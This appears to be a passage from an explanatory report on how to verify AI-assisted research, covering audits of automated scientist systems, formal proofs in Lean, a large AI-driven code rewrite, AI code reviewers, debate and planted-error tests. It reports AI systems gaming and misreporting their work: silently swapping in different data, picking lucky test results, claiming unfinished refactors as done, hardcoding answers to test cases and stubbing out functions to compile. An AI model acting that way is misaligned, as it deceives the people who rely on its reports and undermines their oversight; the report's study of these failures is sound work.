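A paper can report its numbers accurately even when the experiment behind them is flawed. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such flaws in two automated systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training.

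The researchers looked for leaked test data, among other flaws. A model that has trained on the test questions can score well without learning anything general. The researchers randomly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had not seen the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would show that something was wrong.

In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. These scores came from replacing the supplied data with a smaller or artificial set, not from training on the test data. The system sometimes left the replacement out of its papers, so readers would see an excellent result and have no reason to suspect that it came from different data.

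Luo and colleagues also tested for selective reporting. If a system tries several methods and reports whichever did best on the test, part of that score is luck. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

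Some choices were careless but did not favour better results. When Agent Laboratory had to select four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The researchers found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the measure of success that made its results look best.

These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may design better experiments, but more recent tests still find problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that deliberately puts research agents in situations where honest work is difficult. The agents failed or produced flawed work in 34.2% of 231 runs. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary research.

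### What auditors find when they see the code and logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the flaws. It judged 200 projects for each of four types of flaw, and half of each set had the flaw.

| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
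| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that in a later version of the study, accuracy rose from 53.7% with the paper alone to 81.5% with the other material.

The experiment probably makes papers look less informative than they usually are. Some flaws were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing code and logs. The papers may have contained no trace of these flaws, which would have made them impossible to find there. This could explain why accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80%.

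Suppose 20 of 100 projects are flawed. At the rates in the table, even with everything available, this auditor would catch about 16 of them and miss four, but it would also flag 24 of the 80 sound projects. Someone would have to investigate all 40 flagged projects to find the 16 with real problems.

A language model's results don't show how much the extra material would help human experts. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which machine-learning researchers looked for planted errors in an agent-written paper. Half had the code, and the other half also had the agent's saved work and AI tools for asking questions about it. With only four people in each group, the test could detect only a very large difference.

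### Presenting unfinished work as finished

Busy researchers often read only the summary that an AI model writes at the end of a task. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in April 2026 that current models often make these summaries misleading. The account is based mostly on personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult projects with little supervision, so it provides examples but can't show how common the problem is.

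In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said no.

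Research tasks went wrong in similar ways. When a small project involved reproducing a published paper, the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. In another project, AI agents wrote questions meant to require several steps to answer, but the questions already contained the result of one step. When Greenblatt asked to see examples, the model displayed them neatly and mentioned no problem, but it identified the mistake immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

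Greenblatt also found that a second AI reviewer helped but was often misled by the first AI's report. Runs that cheated sometimes looked better to reviewers while achieving less. In alignment research, this pattern would matter most, because choosing the most impressive result would then favour the worst work. A reviewer did better when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for, but this helps only with kinds that somebody has already thought of.

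Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But Greenblatt expected similar behaviour to persist in work that experts disagree on and no program can check.

Companies test a related behaviour by giving models coding tasks that have no honest solution. For example, the tests might require a function to return both 3 and 4 for the same input. The model should report that this can't be done, but it could instead write code that detects which test is running and returns the value that test requires, or just say that it has finished.

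The 45% cheating rate for Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned earlier comes from tasks like these. Bowkis and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure for GPT-5.5, which falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The two figures can't be used to rank the models, because cheating on a test is different from lying about the result, and a model can cheat and openly admit it. Greenblatt gives a cheating rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, but that model had been clearly instructed not to cheat, whereas the 45% rate was Opus 4.7's default behaviour.

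These percentages describe how the models behave on tasks where they must either cheat or admit failure. Such tasks may be common in alignment research, where nobody knows whether some problems can be solved. Most everyday tasks do have a solution, so the percentages are not the rate of false claims in everyday work. All three models are also older than the current ones, which may behave differently.

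### Faster progress on tasks with clear answers

Errors in AI-assisted research matter more if AI is doing a lot of the research. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

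Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes mainly from a scale that combines many benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

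A faster rise in benchmark scores is good evidence that AI-assisted research works when a benchmark can measure the result. If hidden errors had ruined most of that research, the models shouldn't have improved so quickly. But the faster rise doesn't show whether AI has also sped up research that nobody can score, or whether such research contains more mistakes than before.

An uneven speed-up could be a problem even if all the research were correct. Suppose AI halves the time needed for the parts of a project that can be clearly scored and does nothing for the rest. If those parts make up three-quarters of the work of building a more capable model but a quarter of the work of showing that it is safe, building the model takes 37.5% less time and showing that it is safe takes 12.5% less. A company would then have new models sooner relative to the evidence about their safety.

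METR has also begun testing models on tasks that require more judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new ways to evaluate AI systems, a central part of alignment research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

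These results support the view that AI is weaker at research that is hard to judge, but not that its failures there go unnoticed, since METR's staff evidently noticed them. A model would be more dangerous if its designs looked useful to the staff but measured the wrong thing.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how many errors survive review in alignment research done with AI and without it. The claim that AI's mistakes are harder to catch than human ones therefore remains a prediction. The evidence that comes closest covers different parts of the question:

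| Evidence | Alignment research? | Human work for comparison? | Measures errors that reviewers miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision | Yes | Yes, two researchers | No, it compares scores |
| Agents reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour | Yes | Yes, ideas from 28 researchers | No, it compares scores and counts detected cheating |
| Luo and colleagues' audit | No | No | Yes, but the reviewer is a language model |
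| Human reviews of FARS papers | A small part | No | No, it counts problems that reviewers reported |

Luo and colleagues' audit comes closest to the measurement needed here, because the researchers knew which projects were flawed before the auditor saw them. Without that knowledge, a study can count only the errors that somebody found, and a low count could mean either good work or poor reviewing.

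A direct test would give the same alignment questions to experts with and without AI, then have other experts review the results without knowing which experts had used AI. The organisers would also need to identify the errors that the reviewers missed, which they could do reliably by using questions whose answers they know but have kept from everyone taking part. That wouldn't work for the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, which have no known answers.

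## Which checks keep quality from falling behind appearance?

Good prose can sway a tired reviewer, but it doesn't affect a program that checks every step of a proof. Tests also depend very little on a reader's impression, AI reviewers depend on it more, and tools that help people judge for themselves depend on it most. The checks that are hardest to fool also apply to the smallest share of work.

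### Proofs that a computer checks

In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check it without understanding the overall idea. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small part of the language, checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. It would reject proofs that look right but assume their conclusion, such as those Demski got from earlier models.

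On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
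- The code compiles.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The proof's length doesn't weaken this check, because line 16,000,000 gets the same scrutiny as line 1. Checking is also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker verified the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64.

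People still have to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis it is a single line, which means roughly that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The line and the definitions behind it come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had already vetted them.

A theorem can easily be stated incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But this version is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless in practice, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that made the theorem true but much easier to prove would be worse, because Lean would accept the proof.

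Readers may also wrongly assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to the Xena blog, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Other statements are too long to check quickly. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the trickiest ones carefully.

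Proof software can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a proof. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for cutting up a piece of text, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, and listing the proof's assumptions exposed the trick, because one of them was that the compiler is correct.

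Mathematicians guard against bugs in proof checkers by running several checkers written by different people. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bugs unless told to.

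Most proofs need modest computing power, but some can need a lot. To compile an earlier AI-written proof of 13 million lines, the blog's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The greater limitation is that people can prove only what they can state. A programmer could prove that an archive importer never writes outside its folder, but only after thinking of that requirement. Nobody has a formal statement of "this AI system pursues the goals people intend", so no proof checker can certify an overall safety assessment.

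### Tests that already exist

A functional test can check only what somebody thought to test. Tests are therefore most useful where people have spent years finding out what a program has to do, so rewriting an established program is a good use of AI.

Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code written in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all of it to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

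Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

The tests also guarded against code that compiles but doesn't do its job. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then changed the instructions and told the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

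Even so, the rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also updated a list that the program needed. The equivalent line in Rust looks almost identical, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the update was removed too. The version that developers use for debugging still worked. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

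Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, though it includes only those people have found. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, so users are probably better off. The project is good evidence that AI can do a huge job well when thorough tests already exist. It is much weaker evidence about new software, where nobody has written those tests yet.

After the merge, the team added fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. About 100 billion runs on the parts of Bun that read code and data files led to around 15 fixes. Fuzzing can produce inputs that no developer would have thought of, but somebody still has to define which failures count, beyond obvious ones like crashes. If an importer wrote a file to the wrong folder without crashing, a fuzzer would miss it unless someone had programmed it to check for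 misplaced files.

AI can easily write the missing tests, but they may contain the same gaps as the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI-written test suites concentrated on the kinds of errors that language models make and neglected the more varied errors of human programmers.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for problems that no test covers, but it relies on judgement, and it can miss real problems or report false ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early large study from OpenAI, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. The researchers hired contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors were supposed to confirm that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least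 one of three tries. Raters who knew about the planted bug then compared critiques of the altered code, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" uses the `/safedir` task from Perry and colleagues' experiment as one of its examples. ChatGPT's code checked only the start of the path, and CriticGPT pointed out the flaw and suggested a safer check.

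CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed code for a living. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries. The researchers also say that better human reviewers surely exist.

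The paper's abstract says raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same percentage, but for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques, so it is unclear which is right.

The critic also produced far more false alarms and trivial criticisms than people did. When contractors started from its draft, they often deleted comments but only occasionally added new ones. Together, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented problems. The contractors therefore helped mostly by filtering out false alarms, which does not catch bugs the critic missed.

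The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique decided in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers substantially lower only 6% of the time. This suggests that the critic found real problems, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have deferred to a persuasive critique.

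### Fewer comments or fewer missed bugs

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on all of its own pull requests. It can read the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer miss some bugs so that developers wouldn't start ignoring it. The researchers want a comment to appear only when its expected value is positive:

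value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses eight. The break-even point is about 21%. If the possible bug would let an attacker into a public server, catching it could save weeks of work, so even a doubtful comment would be worth reading. Teams can adjust how selective the reviewer is, and they probably should for an archive importer.

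Other tests of AI review are less encouraging. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight leading models 350 pull requests from open-source projects. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found between 15% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised, and they did worse when given more of the surrounding code. Kumar supplied a fixed bundle of text, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed and run the program, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kumar's measure also favours people, since it doesn't count real bugs that a model found but the human reviewers missed.

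AI reviewers have improved quickly at finding known types of vulnerability. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that models found and fixed roughly half of the vulnerabilities in October 2024 and about 75% to 80% in September 2025. Scanners had already flagged all of these vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't cover the kind that scanners miss. The bottleneck in that study was checking the scanners' warnings by hand, and someone has to check an AI reviewer's warnings in a similar way.

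More detailed instructions don't always help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that elaborate prompts can make models more likely to fault correct code. This matters most when the reviewer can edit the program. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and an AI reviewer repairs eight of them but breaks four (5%) of the 80 correct ones. That leaves 16 wrong programs, including four that were correct before the review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore counts both the programs a reviewer repairs and those it breaks, rather than relying on how plausible its comments sound.

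### Do the author and the reviewer share blind spots?

In the Bun rewrite, two separate copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs in code that compiled and looked reasonable, such as one that would have released the same memory twice. A fresh copy of a model has no earlier reasoning to bias it toward approving the code, so using one is an easy improvement over asking the copy that wrote the code to check its own work. But both copies have the same training, and the 19 regressions got past these reviewers as well as the tests.

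OpenAI's code reviewer also uses the same underlying model that writes the code. Developers changed their code in response to 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by AI, compared with 53% on human-written ones. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster when it had less computing time. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of bugs when reviewing as when writing, or because the bugs in AI-written code are subtler. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the comment figures that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code.

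Their test on known bugs can't detect the most worrying blind spots, because it used problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and a person had confirmed. If every generation of the reviewer overlooks a certain kind of bug, that kind isn't in the test.

Using a different company's model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. People would presumably agree more often than that too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is more troubling that larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

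Two reviews by the same model find partly different problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that 52.2% of all the problems reported by either review appeared in both. If each review reported ten problems, they would share about seven. A second review therefore finds some new problems, but two clean reviews are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

A reviewer can also check code against a written specification rather than only its own expectations. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites an industrial trial in which using a specification raised developers' adoption of review suggestions by 90.9% relative to an ordinary AI reviewer. Adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were right, and a reviewer would probably still miss a requirement that the specification left out.

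### Helping people judge for themselves

Evidence lets a reviewer check a verdict instead of having to trust it or redo the work. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper, but got about three-quarters of its verdicts right with the logs and code. Evidence doesn't always help people reject bad advice, though. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

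Reading the evidence takes time, and it can mislead if an AI chooses all of it. Debate is meant to address this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge may then need to settle only the one point that decides the disagreement, instead of evaluating the whole argument.

Researchers have tested debate mostly on multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, cited by McAleese and colleagues, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. By contrast, in the RLHF experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, evaluators judging a single model's argument made more errors after training had made the model more convincing. Persuasive skill seems less dangerous when an equally skilled debater argues the other side.

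But the answers to those questions are in the story, so an honest debater can point to the relevant passage. McAleese and colleagues call this a toy setting. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would work as well for a safety assessment. Judges would still face questions on which experts disagree, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. Debate also breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment must combine many uncertain results that may share the same mistake. Two debaters trained on the same data could both overlook that mistake.

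Another idea is to give people less to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could then check thoroughly. Researchers would score these studies by testing how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. A high score would show that the studies were faithful to the original research, including any errors in it.

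### Testing the checks themselves

Testing whether any of these methods works on alignment research requires hard-to-judge tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose three ways to get them.

One check is to use tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. For example, students could review code for security flaws with and without help from an AI debate, and security engineers could then grade their verdicts. If the debate moved the students' judgement closer to the engineers', it would have helped people evaluate work beyond their own ability. The experiment takes experts' time and can't detect errors that the experts make. It also assumes that a method that helps novices judge more like experts would help experts judge work beyond their own ability.

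Another check is to use finished research that appeared after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and compare how it continues with what people did. They could also have non-experts tackle the same problem with AI help, and vary the size of the team and how it reviews results. Each new model has probably been trained on the results used to test the last one, so researchers would keep running out of usable projects. Testing older, weaker models leaves more projects to choose from, but those models may not behave like new ones. Like Clymer's similar test, this one can't reward an agent for correcting a mistake that the whole field shares.

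In the last proposal, one team has an AI agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The first team has a record of every change, so it can tell which mistakes the second team missed without judging the whole collection.

Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, along with nine real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find:

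estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found = 9 / 0.6 = 15

That would leave six real errors undiscovered. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between two and 16 undiscovered. If the real errors were half as likely to be found as the planted ones, there would be about 30 in total and 21 would remain.

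So the planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult. In the CriticGPT study, planted bugs were harder for people to find, and more serious on average, than bugs ChatGPT had made. But contractors had already caught all of the ChatGPT bugs in the comparison, so those bugs may have been easier to find than the ones nobody caught.

Planting errors takes effort and reviewers' time, and it requires careful records so that no planted error ends up in a real safety assessment. But it may also keep reviewers alert. If the organisers planted one error in every 20 items, the expert in the earlier example, who found a real error only once in 33 hours, would encounter a planted one about every three hours. The expert could also learn afterwards which planted errors they had missed.

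The method measures how well reviewers find the kinds of errors the team thought to plant. If everyone involved believes the same wrong theory about how AI agents behave, nobody will plant errors that depend on the theory being wrong, and papers that assume the theory will look sound to both teams.
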